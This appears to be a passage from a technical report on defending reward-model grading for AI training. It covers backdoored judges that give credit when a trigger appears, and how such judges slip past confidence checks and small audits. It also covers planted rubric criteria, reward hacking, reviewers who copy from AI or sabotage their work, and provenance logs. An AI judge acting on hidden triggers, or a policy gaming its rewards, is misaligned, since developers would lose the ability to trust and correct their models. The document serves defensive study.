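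A poor judge saves little human work, however. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied yes-or-no scores and proved that, even with unlimited judge scores, the best unbiased correction multiplies the value of each human label by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. They also proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge is right no more often than the model it grades. Such a judge can at best make each human label worth two, so the developer still needs at least half as many labels as without a judge.

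The savings can be much smaller, even with high agreement. Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time. A judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time but provides no information. A judge that correctly judges 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones also has 90% agreement, but it makes 300 human labels as informative as about 492. A judge like those in the Singapore study, which accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones, agrees with people 91% of the time but makes 300 labels only as informative as about 318.

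Dorner and colleagues tested this on existing benchmarks and found that yes-or-no judging gave more than a twofold gain only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Stratified sampling, which draws separately from different groups of responses, rarely changed this for the strongest models. The same limits apply to poorly instructed human raters if they are no more accurate than the model.

A better judge can save more, and the limit rises to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades. Rubrics may help by making judging easier than answering, but only if they are sound. For example, the bicarbonate rubric specifies which dose the judge should look for.

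### Passing on uncertain decisions

Another way to save human work is to trust the judge only when it is confident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a cheap judge, passes its uncertain decisions to a stronger one, and leaves a case undecided if no judge is confident enough. It uses about 500 human-labeled comparisons to set each judge's confidence threshold. The threshold starts very high and drops step by step as long as a statistical upper limit on the judge's rate of disagreement with people stays below a target.

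Judges tend to overstate their own confidence, so Jung and colleagues measure it by asking the judge the same question up to five times, each time after showing it a different set of human decisions as examples. They count confidence as low if the answers differ.

On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to decide every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the new method decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 handled 17.5% of the evaluations. People disagreed with one another more on the cases the method left undecided. A developer could send those cases to human reviewers, but they would have to review about 37,000 of every 100,000 comparisons.

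A backdoored judge would probably pass this check, because it can be both wrong and confident. The trigger is in the response, so it is present all five times, and the judge gives the same answer whichever examples it is shown. The 500 labeled cases might not reveal the problem either, since a rare trigger may not appear in any of them.

The guarantee also concerns average agreement across confident decisions. If triggered responses make up 1% of these decisions and the judge is wrong about every one, average agreement falls by at most one percentage point. The guarantee assumes that the labeled cases resemble the ones the judge will see later. It held when Jung and colleagues used different models' answers for calibration and testing, but they did not test an attack.

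Relying on the judge to flag cases it is unsure about is no safer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that judges rarely abstained, although the strong ones agreed with physicians almost as well as individual physicians did. A developer who sends uncertain cases to human reviewers should therefore also send them a random sample of the confident ones.

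Passing cases on does not help against an altered rubric either, because the stronger judge would apply the same rubric.

### When the reviewers are unreliable

Human reviewers can be compromised too. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 404 Media, September 2026) reported that contractors working to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor admitted this and shared a termination letter that mentioned the "authenticity" of their work, and another said it happened all the time. These accounts are anonymous and give no reliable rate, but some of the projects employed more than 10,000 contractors. Mercor, which hired two of the people Cox spoke to, said it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches.

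Cox's report is about contractors who produce or review training data, not people who check judges, but a developer might well hire both from the same firms. If half the reviewers copy their answers from a model that shares the judge's error, the reviewers will notice at most half of the bad decisions. The sample needed to find an error rate of 1% then doubles from 299 to 598, and if all the reviewers copy from such a model, no sample is large enough.

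Sabotage is possible too. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

Catching reviewers who use AI is difficult. According to Cox, one document for people who check other contractors' work tells them to look for an overall pattern instead of using AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable. Statistical tests may not help much either. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model blended in with human annotators when rating movies, but did not find this for political fact-checking.

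One partial defense is to include *known-answer items*, also called golden questions, whose correct answers the developer already knows. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of these items should be the square root of the number of labels a person provides, so someone who provides 400 labels would get 20. Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no items has only a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 right. Reviewers may recognize the items if the pool is small, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that reviewers can defeat the check by colluding.

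A reviewer who copies from a good model will also pass most known-answer items. To catch copying, the developer could include errors that people have confirmed but language models usually miss, such as the invalid comments that fooled all 14 judges in the Singapore study. The developer would need to replace these items regularly as models improve. A saboteur who lies about only one subject will still pass unless some items cover that subject.

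*Blind duplicates* are cases that reviewers grade twice without knowing it. A reviewer who answers yes-or-no questions at random will match their earlier answers only half the time. This check mainly catches carelessness, because a reviewer who copies from a model may be very consistent.

Giving the case to a second, independent reviewer also protects against sabotage. If 10% of reviewers are dishonest and the developer assigns cases at random, both reviewers are dishonest about 1% of the time. This protection disappears if both copy from the same model, or if one firm employs them and tells them what to approve. Because honest physicians often disagree, the developer needs a third person to settle differences before blaming either reviewer.

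Reviewers should not see the judge's verdict before giving their own. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people shown a model's suggestions often adopted them. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. Evaluating models against the resulting annotations raised F1 scores by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

Some reviewers should also grade responses without the rubric, since people who follow a planted criterion will credit the planted behavior just as judges do. Having people read the rubrics can help, though a harmful edit may look like an improvement, as it did to the language model that compared rubrics for Ding and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues had a second physician review every case, and senior clinicians then audited a random sample of about 20% of the remaining cases, including their rubrics. An audit of that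 size has only about a 20% chance of including a given altered rubric, and an attacker would have to alter 14 rubrics before it had a 95% chance of including at least one.

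## Rubric provenance records and separation of authors from operators

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Users had asked about baseball, video games and a streaming service's name. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, but xAI did not explain how or name the person responsible. Newsday (2025) attributed the change to an employee. This was the second such case that year. In February, according to an xAI co-founder, an employee had changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone at the company.

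xAI promised three changes. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every edit. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. And a team on duty around the clock would respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

This edit changed a deployed chatbot's prompt, not a rubric, so xAI could end its effect by restoring the old text. A policy trained on an altered rubric keeps what it has learned even after someone corrects the rubric. The Grok edit was also easy to notice, because a professor who posted a photo from a dog show got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Damage from a rubric may take hundreds of training steps to appear, and the developer then needs to know which version of the rubric was in use at each step.

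Two of xAI's promises have close equivalents for rubrics: publishing every prompt change resembles a provenance record, and requiring review resembles separation of duties.

### What a provenance record contains

The table shows a record for an invented edit to the bicarbonate rubric, in which a contractor changes the recommended dose for the first four hours from 150 milliequivalents to 780.

| Field | Example | Use |
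|---|---|---|
| Content hash | 7c1e… | Identifies the exact text and weights |
| Author | Physician 212 | Links the rubric to the author's other work |
| Editor | Contractor 87 | Shows who made this change |
| Reason | "Match the deficit in the reference answer" | Lets a reviewer compare the stated aim with the change |
| Approver | Reviewer 14 | Shows who accepted the change |
| Validation results | 81% agreement with physicians before and after | Shows what the developer tested |
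| Judge version | Hash of the judge's weights and prompt | Shows which judge produced those results |
| Training runs | Run B, from step 120 | Shows which models may have learned from the rubric |

A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single digit of the text gives a completely different code. The hash should cover the criteria's weights as well as their wording, because somebody could change the reward by raising a weight from 1 to 5 and leaving the wording the same. Hashes for all 20,166 rubrics in the medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues would take up only about 1.3 megabytes.

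Recording the judge's version is harder when the developer rents the judge, because only the provider can compute a hash of its weights. The developer can instead record the model's name, the date and the results of rerunning old test cases.

The training program should fill in the last field itself whenever it loads a rubric. A second incident at xAI illustrates the risk of relying on people to keep the history. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that a code update in July brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* points out that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from its published prompt history, which the company updated by hand. xAI said the cause was a change to the surrounding code, so even a complete list of prompt edits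 might have missed the line. A log of the text the system loaded would have included it.

The training program can also reject any rubric whose hash has no recorded approval. Without this check, an employee can skip the review, and the only evidence in the log will be a missing entry.

### Signatures and append-only logs

A record is little use if the person who made a bad edit can later rewrite it. To prevent this, each person signs their entries with a private key, a secret number that only they should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the entry. However, anyone who steals a reviewer's private key can approve rubrics in that reviewer's name.

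Signatures protect single entries, but somebody could still delete one. An *append-only log* exposes deletions by linking each entry to those before it. If $e_t$ is entry number $t$ and $H$ is the hash function, the log computes

$$h_t=H(h_{t-1}\,\|\,e_t)$$

where $\|$ means that the program joins the two texts before hashing them. Deleting or changing entry 40 changes $h_{40}$ and every later value. An insider who controls the whole log could recompute all of these values, so the developer should regularly send the latest one to somebody outside the insider's control, such as an auditor. The rewritten log would then no longer match the auditor's copy.

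None of this stops an authorized person from entering false information. Contractor 87 can sign a misleading reason, and the log will store it as written.

### Three standards from software security

Software companies already keep similar records to show that the program a customer installs came from the code their developers reviewed. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for linking the steps in between. The project's owner signs a *layout*, which lists the steps, the people or machines allowed to perform each one, and the files each step may change. Whoever performs a step signs a *link*, which contains hashes of the files that went in and came out. Before installation, a program checks the signatures and confirms that each step used exactly the files an earlier step produced.

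A layout for rubrics could have four steps: writing, validation, approval and training. A check would compare the hash of the rubric loaded for training with the hash of the approved one, and would fail if somebody had changed a dose in the rubric after approval. The layout could also let rubric authors change rubric files but not the judge's prompt.

in-toto can require several parties to perform a step separately and report the same result. This guards against what Torres-Arias and colleagues call a *fake-check*, in which somebody signs results for tests that failed or never took place. A developer could have two teams validate each rubric. Judges often give slightly different answers when rerun, however, so the teams would have to compare their results within a tolerance, whereas in-toto compares exact hashes.

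Torres-Arias and colleagues, who designed in-toto, examined 30 past attacks on software suppliers and estimated that their three deployments of the system could have addressed between 83% and 100% of them. In-toto's full guarantees assume that no developer is dishonest. A dishonest participant, like an attacker with a stolen key, can corrupt the step assigned to the key they hold but not the others. With rubrics, a dishonest author is one of the main dangers, and the author's step determines what the policy learns.

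SLSA, an industry specification, deals more directly with people who edit text. Version 1.2 added four levels for managing source code (SLSA, 2025). The table applies the requirements in SLSA's *Source* to rubrics.

| Level | Requirement for code | Equivalent for rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system | Give every rubric version its own identifier |
| 2 | Preserve the history and record who changed what, and when | Keep signed records that nobody can rewrite |
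| 3 | Enforce the organization's rules continuously | Block rubrics that skip validation |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change | Have somebody other than the editor approve each edit |

Several details of the SLSA specification would work well for rubrics. Approval applies only to the final version, so an author who corrects a rubric after review would need a new approval. Approval also applies to only one use, so a rubric approved for evaluating models would need another review before it could set rewards. A SLSA level doesn't cover versions from before an organization adopted the rules, so a developer that starts keeping records today would still have to review its existing rubrics.

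SLSA's rule for automated editors is harder to apply. An organization may exempt a trusted program from two-person review if no single person can influence the program's identity or code. A language model that rewrites rubrics during training should not qualify, because the policy's responses and web pages can influence what it writes. But people can hardly review thousands of revisions in one project, as the video-script experiments would have required. SLSA also warns that someone who controls both a personal account and a bot can use one to approve the other's changes. Whoever writes the instructions for a rubric-writing model should therefore not approve its rubrics.

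The third standard covers AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature over a list of file hashes, and the files can include weights, settings and datasets. A developer could use the same format to sign the rubrics, judge prompt and combining rule together, so that nobody could replace one of them unnoticed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a free tool that checks such a signature against the identity of the claimed signer.

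The format did not yet support custom fields when it came out in June 2025, and a rubric record would need them to list the reason and the approver. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) discusses building fuller tamper-proof records for models. Maruseac and colleagues mention a joint effort with the coalition to add training data sources, model version and hardware, but not rubrics.

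### From one bad answer to a list of models

Suppose that, two months after the bicarbonate edit, a physician doing spot checks finds a response that recommends 780 milliequivalents in the first four hours. The developer looks up the prompt's rubric and finds Contractor 87's change. The developer then searches the log for the rubric's hash and gets an incomplete list of the training runs that loaded it.

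| Run | Connection to the altered rubric | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ended before the edit | Not affected |
| B | Used the altered rubric from step 120 | Later checkpoints are suspect |
| C | Had the altered rubric in its dataset but stopped before reaching the prompt | Not affected |
| D | Used a corrected rubric but started from B's last checkpoint | Suspect because of its starting weights |
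| E | Trained on answers written by B | Suspect because of its data |

Run C shows why the log should list the prompts used at each step. If a run uses 64 of the 20,166 prompts per step, one pass through the data takes 316 steps. A run that stopped after 100 steps had about a 32% chance of reaching the bicarbonate prompt. If the log listed only the dataset's version, the developer would have to treat this run as suspect.

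A search for the hash would miss runs D and E, which never loaded the altered rubric. To find them, the developer also needs a record of each model's starting weights and training data. A fault can spread quickly through these weights and data, as the goblin habit did in OpenAI's models. The developer should also look for judges trained on run B's answers and for rubrics that run B's model wrote.

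The record can also help the developer find other bad edits. If Contractor 87 has changed 400 rubrics, the developer can review those before the rest of the 20,166. Reviewer 14's other approvals are worth rechecking too, although a reviewer who missed one bad edit may simply have been careless.

A model on the list may be harmless, since one altered rubric among thousands may have had no lasting effect. The developer has to ask each suspect model about bicarbonate and other doses and compare the answers with those from Run A. If B's answers are worse, the safest repair is to return to its last checkpoint before step 120 and continue training with the corrected rubric.

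Finding the cause can take experiments even when the suspect text is short. xAI ran several tests on Grok's instructions in July before it identified three lines as the cause, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). Changing a prompt and asking the chatbot again takes little effort, but each such test of a rubric could require a new training run.

### Harmful edits with valid records

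A provenance record shows who approved an edit, but not whether the edit is harmful. The most damaging edit that Ding and colleagues found raised the judge's accuracy on the benchmark. Its provenance record would have listed a plausible reason, a real approver and an improved validation result, all with valid signatures.

SLSA has the same limitation for code. SLSA's older draft *Source integrity threats* excludes three failures from the specification's scope: two trusted people who conspire, a reviewer who approves a harmful change because it looks harmless, and a reviewer who approves a change without reading it. SLSA also does not guarantee the quality of the code.

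SLSA requires the system to show reviewers clearly what a change would do. A comparison of the old and new text is often enough for code, but the reviewer of a rubric change should also see which of the judge's decisions change. In the case above, target accuracy fell by 27.9 points, so at least 27.9% of the decisions must have gone from right to wrong. A reviewer who looked at 20 random pairs from the target domain would, on average, see at least five or six newly wrong choices. If the pairs had come from the benchmark instead, the edit would have looked good.

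### Separation of duties

A provenance record is useful mainly after something has gone wrong, while separation of duties is meant to prevent an improper change to the rubric. Its best-known formulation in computer security is the Clark–Wilson model, which David Clark and David Wilson published in 1987. They argued that businesses care less about keeping data secret than about preventing fraud and error, and they took their methods from accounting. If one employee can order goods, confirm delivery and authorize payment, that employee can pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrive. If a different person handles each step, the same fraud requires several people to collude.

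In the Clark–Wilson model, people can change important data only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. Whoever certifies a program may not run it. For a grader, the list could let only authors edit rubrics and only operators run the judge, with nobody in both roles. The person who maintains the list should not have either role.

Small teams may not have enough people for permanent roles. Nash and Poland discuss *dynamic* separation of duty in commercial systems, which restricts people based on what they have already done. One employee could write a medical rubric and approve a colleague's legal rubric, as long as nobody approves their own work. However, two people who regularly approve each other's rubrics may become lenient or start trading favors.

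No published experiment appears to have tested provenance records or separation of duties on graders. The review of judge security by Al Masoud and colleagues sorts 45 studies into attacks on judges, attacks that use judges, defenses that use judges, evaluations of judges, and security applications. None of these categories is about provenance or separation of duties. The case for both controls therefore rests on experience with software and on reasoning about what each person could do.

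An attack on the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap resembles a planted criterion. According to SLSA, a contractor with access to the project's code added a change that redirected funds to the contractor. A second reviewer could have caught the change, but the purpose of a harmful rubric edit may not be as obvious to someone reading it.

### What one party or two can do

Suppose one party writes the rubrics and another runs the judges. A third, the approver, decides which rubrics and judges may enter training and which trained models the developer may release. The table covers the case where the training program loads only approved rubrics.

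| Who is dishonest | What they can do | What could still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Submit a harmful edit that looks like an improvement | The approver's review of changed decisions |
| Operator | Alter the running judge or report false decisions | Re-grading by somebody else |
| Approver | Block repairs, or choose the most harmful of several honest versions | A log of rejected versions |
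| Author and operator | Test edits on the real judge until one passes, or report false validation results | A separate validation by the approver |
| Author and approver | Put a planted criterion into training with a valid record | An operator who reads the rubric, or a check without it |
| Operator and approver | Approve a backdoored judge | A held-out judge or human spot checks |

The operator is the weakest point because they can do serious damage without an accomplice. An approver can examine a rubric before anyone uses it, but training uses the judge's decisions as soon as they arrive, so someone outside the operator's team has to re-grade a sample of them. Rerunning the same judge would catch an operator who reports false decisions, but catching a backdoor in the judge's weights requires a different judge or a person, because the same judge would repeat its mistakes.

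Even an honest rewording of a rubric can make a judge less accurate, so an approver with several versions to choose from could pick a damaging one without having written any of them.

Two other people can defeat this arrangement. Whoever runs the training program can change the combining rule or replace the scores after the judge returns them. An administrator who controls the permissions can give one person all three roles. Similarly, anyone who steals an in-toto project owner's key can rewrite the layout and take over the entire process. A developer should therefore require two people to approve changes to the training code and the permissions, as it does for rubrics.

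Separating authors from approvers makes dishonesty less likely to succeed, but the benefit shrinks as teams grow. If each person has a 1% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, the chance that a particular author and a particular approver are both dishonest is 0.01%. With 20 authors and five approvers, the chance of at least one dishonest person in each group is 0.9%, almost as high as the risk from a single person with full control. Assigning approvers at random helps because, if one of the five is dishonest, a dishonest author has only a one-in-five chance of getting that approver for any given edit, and each failed attempt risks exposure.

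The author and the approver may not be independent. A manager in charge of both can pressure both, and so can an owner of two supposedly separate firms. Neither would have to recruit a conspirator, since employees may approve a change just because their boss wants it.

Approval also takes a lot of time. At five minutes per rubric, one person would need about 1,680 hours to read the 20,166 rubrics in the medical dataset once. To save time, a developer could review edits more closely than original rubrics, or concentrate on sensitive subjects, but an attacker who knew this would plant the criterion where review was lighter.

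### Hiding the judge's output from authors

A stricter form of separation prevents authors from seeing how the judge applies their rubrics. A dishonest author who can see the judge's decisions can try several versions of an edit and keep the most damaging one that passes validation. Hiding the decisions may also keep honest authors from weakening their rubrics. If they see that the judge often misapplies a criterion about dosing by body weight, some may replace it with one that is easier to apply, such as whether the response mentions a dose. The judge would make fewer mistakes, but the policy would learn less about safe dosing.

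The protection is limited, because an author who doesn't know which judge the developer uses can still practice on a substitute. Hiding the target domain's prompts might be more effective, since the author would not know which decisions to shift. But this is possible only when one general rubric covers many prompts, because anyone who writes a separate rubric for each prompt has to see the prompts.

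Honest authors also need the judge's output to fix their rubrics. In the fever example, the judge credited a response that mentioned a dose without tying it to the child's weight. An author who saw this mistake could reword the criterion to require an amount per kilogram.

Separation slows repairs even when the author knows what to fix, because the new version must still pass validation and approval. If a training run completes 50 steps a day and the review takes two days, the policy trains on the faulty rubric for another 100 steps. In some of Wang and colleagues' medical runs, hacking began within 100 steps.

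Developers could let operators pause a prompt immediately but not change its rubric. A paused prompt would contribute nothing to training until the approver accepted a repair. This is safer than letting an operator delete a criterion, since deleting the aspirin-warning criterion, for example, would remove the reward for giving that warning. A dishonest operator could still use pauses to keep the policy from learning about a subject, so the log should include every pause, and each should expire unless someone else renews it.

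The operator could make a similar compromise with the judge's output by giving authors its decisions on a small set of responses they did not choose, and logging every request. A few examples are often enough to reveal an ambiguous criterion. Someone searching for a harmful wording would probably want results for many versions, and an unusual number of requests would give the approver a reason to look more closely. Nobody has measured how well such edits work with different levels of access, so it is unknown how much feedback an attacker needs.

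### Vendors that supply tasks and graders together

Many developers buy rubrics from firms that also supply the tasks. This is especially common for training AI agents, which practice in simulated workplaces with software and documents, called *environments*. Barber and Denain call environments central to training at the leading AI companies and cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year.

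Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes three parts of an environment: a "world" of messages and files, copies of common applications, and tasks. Each task includes a prompt and a verifier, which can be a rubric or a program that tests the result. Vendors often sell these parts together. iMerit's *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms* advertises packs that combine simulated workplaces, expert-written assignments and evaluation rubrics. Invisible Technologies' *Expert-built RL environments* says the company's experts define the tasks, design the reward rubrics and annotate records of agents' work.

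When the verifier is a rubric, the developer can still choose and run the judge, so the vendor does not control every decision. If the vendor supplies a program instead, it writes both the standard and the code that applies it, and there is no separate operator unless someone else tests or rewrites the program. Other parts of the environment can also affect grading. A document in the simulated workplace, for example, could contain instructions that influence the judge after the agent copies them into its answer. A signature on the rubric alone would not reveal a later change to that document, so the developer should sign the complete package when it arrives.

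Some vendors also help measure the results. In July 2026, Mercor, the data firm that confirmed a security breach that year, bought Deeptune, which makes environments for AI companies. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that experts in Mercor's network write tasks and verifiers, while Deeptune supplies the software in which agents perform the tasks. Mercor also publishes the APEX benchmarks, which score models on professional work. A developer that bought its training tasks from Mercor and then relied on APEX would depend on one company for the environment, the rubric and the benchmark, and a mistaken idea of good work could go unnoticed in all three.

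Payment can reinforce this dependence. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises a program in which selected AI developers train on a dataset first and pay only if it improves their metrics. This encourages the vendor to supply useful data when the developer measures the result with an independent test. If the vendor knows the test, it also has a reason to write rubrics that raise the score without otherwise improving the model.

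A developer can keep using the vendor's environments without buying the whole package. It can run the judge itself, buy its benchmarks elsewhere and have a second firm write some of the rubrics, which would also let it rotate authors. The drawback is duplicated work, since the second firm has to understand the tasks well enough to grade them.

A developer can record which rubrics it received and when, but it needs the vendor's records to see who wrote or changed them before delivery. SLSA suggests that software buyers require such records in their contracts, and AI developers could do the same. Vendors may not want to name their experts, but a permanent ID for each one would still let the developer find every rubric by the same person.

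## The cost of a combined design and its performance against four compromises

No single design covers every part of the grader, so a developer may want to combine several. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 prompts, using each once and sampling 16 responses per prompt. Three cheap judges from different model families grade all 160,000 responses and vote on each criterion. Three frontier judges (the strongest models on sale) re-grade a random 2% of the responses without affecting the reward, and experts re-grade 600 responses, half of which are graded without the rubric. A second firm writes rubrics for 300 prompts kept out of training. A second employee approves every change to a training rubric, and the training program logs each rubric, judge version and vote.

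### The price of judging

This estimate assumes that each grading covers the whole rubric in one call, with 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. For a rubric with 30 criteria, that allows ten output tokens per criterion, enough for a verdict but not for an explanation. Each judge would use 320 million input tokens and 48 million output tokens for the 160,000 gradings.

The table uses standard list prices from late 2026. The prices for GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite are those listed by OpenAI and Google, respectively. The frontier prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Both Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of October.

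| Judge | Input / output price per million tokens | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $56 | $560 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $216 | $2,160 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $560 | $5,600 |
| All three cheap judges | – | $832 | $8,320 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $2,240 | $22,400 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $4,480 | $44,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $5,600 | $56,000 |
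| All three frontier judges, 2% sample | – | $246 | $2,464 |

A frontier judge costs 40 to 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, but even the most expensive one could grade the whole smaller run for $5,600. The results for the 2% sample aren't urgent, so the developer could have it graded for $123 through the providers' batch services, which charge half price. The main judges would usually run at the standard price because their scores are needed promptly during training.

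Several things could raise these bills. If Gemini 4 Argon wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, it would cost $8,640 instead of $2,240, because Google charges for reasoning as output. Responses may get longer during training. The growth Mahmoud and colleagues saw in one medical run would add about 920 input tokens per grading, at Anthropic's rough conversion of four characters per token. Mahmoud and colleagues also went through their prompts five times, and doing the same here would multiply every judging bill by five.

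### The price of people

Expert pay is much higher. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. The next table uses assumed rates of $170 an hour for every expert and $120 for the developer's own staff. The hours are also assumed, and the table excludes any fee for the recruiting firm.

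| Item | Assumption | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cheap judges | Every response | $832 | $8,320 |
| Three frontier judges | 2% of responses | $246 | $2,464 |
| Frontier judges on held-out prompts | 300 prompts, ten checkpoints | $231 | $231 |
| Human checks | 600 checks, 10 minutes each | $17,000 | $17,000 |
| Second set of rubrics | 300 rubrics, 30 minutes each | $25,500 | $25,500 |
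| Review of rubric changes | 2% of rubrics change, 15 minutes each | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Logging and permissions | 80 hours of setup | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| Total | – | $59,409 | $123,115 |

Human labor accounts for about 98% of the smaller budget, and the largest item is the second set of rubrics. The run with ten times as many prompts costs only about twice as much to protect. The chance of finding a given error rate depends on the number of checks, not the size of the run, so 600 checks can still be enough. In the larger budget, reviewing rubric changes becomes the largest item because the number of changes grows with the number of rubrics. A developer can avoid much of this cost by keeping the rubrics fixed during training, but cannot then repair a faulty criterion until the next run.

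The total would be very different if the second set covered every training prompt, as rotation requires. Writing 10,000 rubrics at 30 minutes each would take 5,000 hours and cost $850,000. GPT-6.2 Astra could draft them for about $520, assuming 1,500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per rubric. Having an expert spend five minutes reading each draft would add about $142,000. Without that reading, nobody would have checked whether the second set shares the first set's faults.

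Expert pay also changes the cost comparison between judges and people. With lawyers at $400 an hour, the human checks cost $40,000 and the 300 rubrics cost $60,000. Using one frontier judge for the whole run would cost less than 15% as much as the lawyers' checks.

### A backdoored judge

Suppose one of the three cheap judges credits every criterion whenever a response contains a trigger. The vote reduces that judge's influence, but if the other two judges each err 10% of the time and their errors overlap as much as those of Kohli's judges, about 15% of unmet criteria in responses with the trigger would still get credit.

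If the trigger appears in 0.1% of responses, the 2% sample has a 96% chance of including at least one such response, and the 600 human checks have a 45% chance. The logged votes cover all 160 of these responses at no extra cost. A reviewer could look for a word or phrase that recurs in responses that only one particular judge credited. A lone dissent is not suspicious in itself, since honest judges often disagree.

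To recover, the developer replaces the judge and re-grades the stored responses, which costs $56 to $560 with a cheap judge. The new scores show when undeserved rewards began, so the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training. The budget leaves out the computing cost of this extra training.

A backdoor could still get through if its trigger is too rare to appear in the samples or if two judges share it. Tong and colleagues recommend merging as a defense, but a developer who rents all three judges cannot merge them.

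### A subtly altered rubric

Suppose someone changes 100 of the 10,000 rubrics. All three judges read the altered text, so the vote offers little protection. Rotation would reduce the change's influence, but the $59,409 budget does not include a second rubric for every training prompt.

Approval by a second employee is the main barrier, and it may fail. Ding and colleagues found that people, like the language model, tended to favor the edited rubrics in a blind comparison. The budget therefore allows 15 minutes per edit, so the approver can also look at which of the judge's decisions changed. This review is worthwhile even without an attacker, because Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 0.9 to 4.7 points in three of the four target domains when Ding and colleagues optimized rubrics only for benchmark accuracy.

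Approving edits also doesn't catch anything harmful in the original rubrics. Having experts spend five minutes reading each of the 10,000 rubrics would cost about $142,000, more than twice as much as the rest of the design.

If the changes affect 1% of responses, the 300 human checks without a rubric have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The frontier judges should also grade half of their sample without a rubric, which would include about 16 affected responses. No experiment shows how often people or judges would notice the problem. They would probably recognize a dangerous dose of bicarbonate more easily than a preference for shorter answers.

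The provenance record then identifies the altered rubrics and the models trained on them, but it may point to the wrong person. Ding and colleagues' rubric editor was a language model instructed to correct the judge's mistakes, and the attack worked by presenting some of the judge's correct decisions as mistakes. A human editor could be misled in the same way and sign the change in good faith, so the log should also record the examples the editor saw and who supplied them.

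The changes most likely to get through are those a reasonable reviewer would accept, such as a modest preference for refusing a request without explanation.

### One vendor for the rubric and the judge

A vendor that supplies both a judge and the rubric can tune a harmful rubric to that judge and report false validation results. If the developer keeps the other two judges, those judges can outvote the vendor's judge, but they still follow the vendor's rubric.

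The best way to detect the problem is to grade responses with the second firm's rubrics or with no rubric. The human reviewers help only if they do not work for the vendor, a condition that is easy to overlook when a company such as Mercor supplies both experts and training tasks.

GPT-6 Luna could replace the vendor's judge for the whole run for $56. Replacing the rubrics would cost far more: $850,000 for experts to write 10,000 new ones, or about $142,000 for them to check a model's drafts. A developer who finds the fault late might therefore be tempted to repair only the rubrics that look wrong, but the provenance record would not show which ones are wrong unless the vendor shares its own editing history.

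The combined design would not filter out a preference that the vendor, the second firm and the reviewers all share. For instance, all of them might value long, thorough answers that ordinary users find tiresome.

### Reviewers who use AI

At $170 an hour, a reviewer earns $28.33 for a ten-minute check but could pass the work to Claude Fable 5.1 for 3.5 cents, assuming the model uses as many tokens as a judge does. If every reviewer did this, the developer would pay $17,000 for 600 gradings that the model could do for $21.

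The reviewers in this design do not set rewards, so their answers cannot push the policy in a particular direction during training. The damage is that the developer would miss a warning, believing that people had confirmed the judges' scores when another language model had done so, possibly with the same blind spots.

To detect copying, the developer could add 30 known-answer items that language models usually get wrong, for $850 in expert pay. The developer could also have reviewers do 60 of the 600 checks on supervised computers without access to AI, for about $1,200 in staff time. If the supervised reviewers find more of the judges' errors than the others do, the developer should suspect copying. However, with only 60 supervised checks, a small difference could be due to chance.

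If the log lists who did each check, the developer can discard one reviewer's work and have somebody else repeat it. Repeating all 600 checks would cost another $17,000. The developer should also recheck any choice of judge that relied on the discarded answers. A reviewer who uses AI for only some of the easier cases would probably go undetected.

### Designs against compromises

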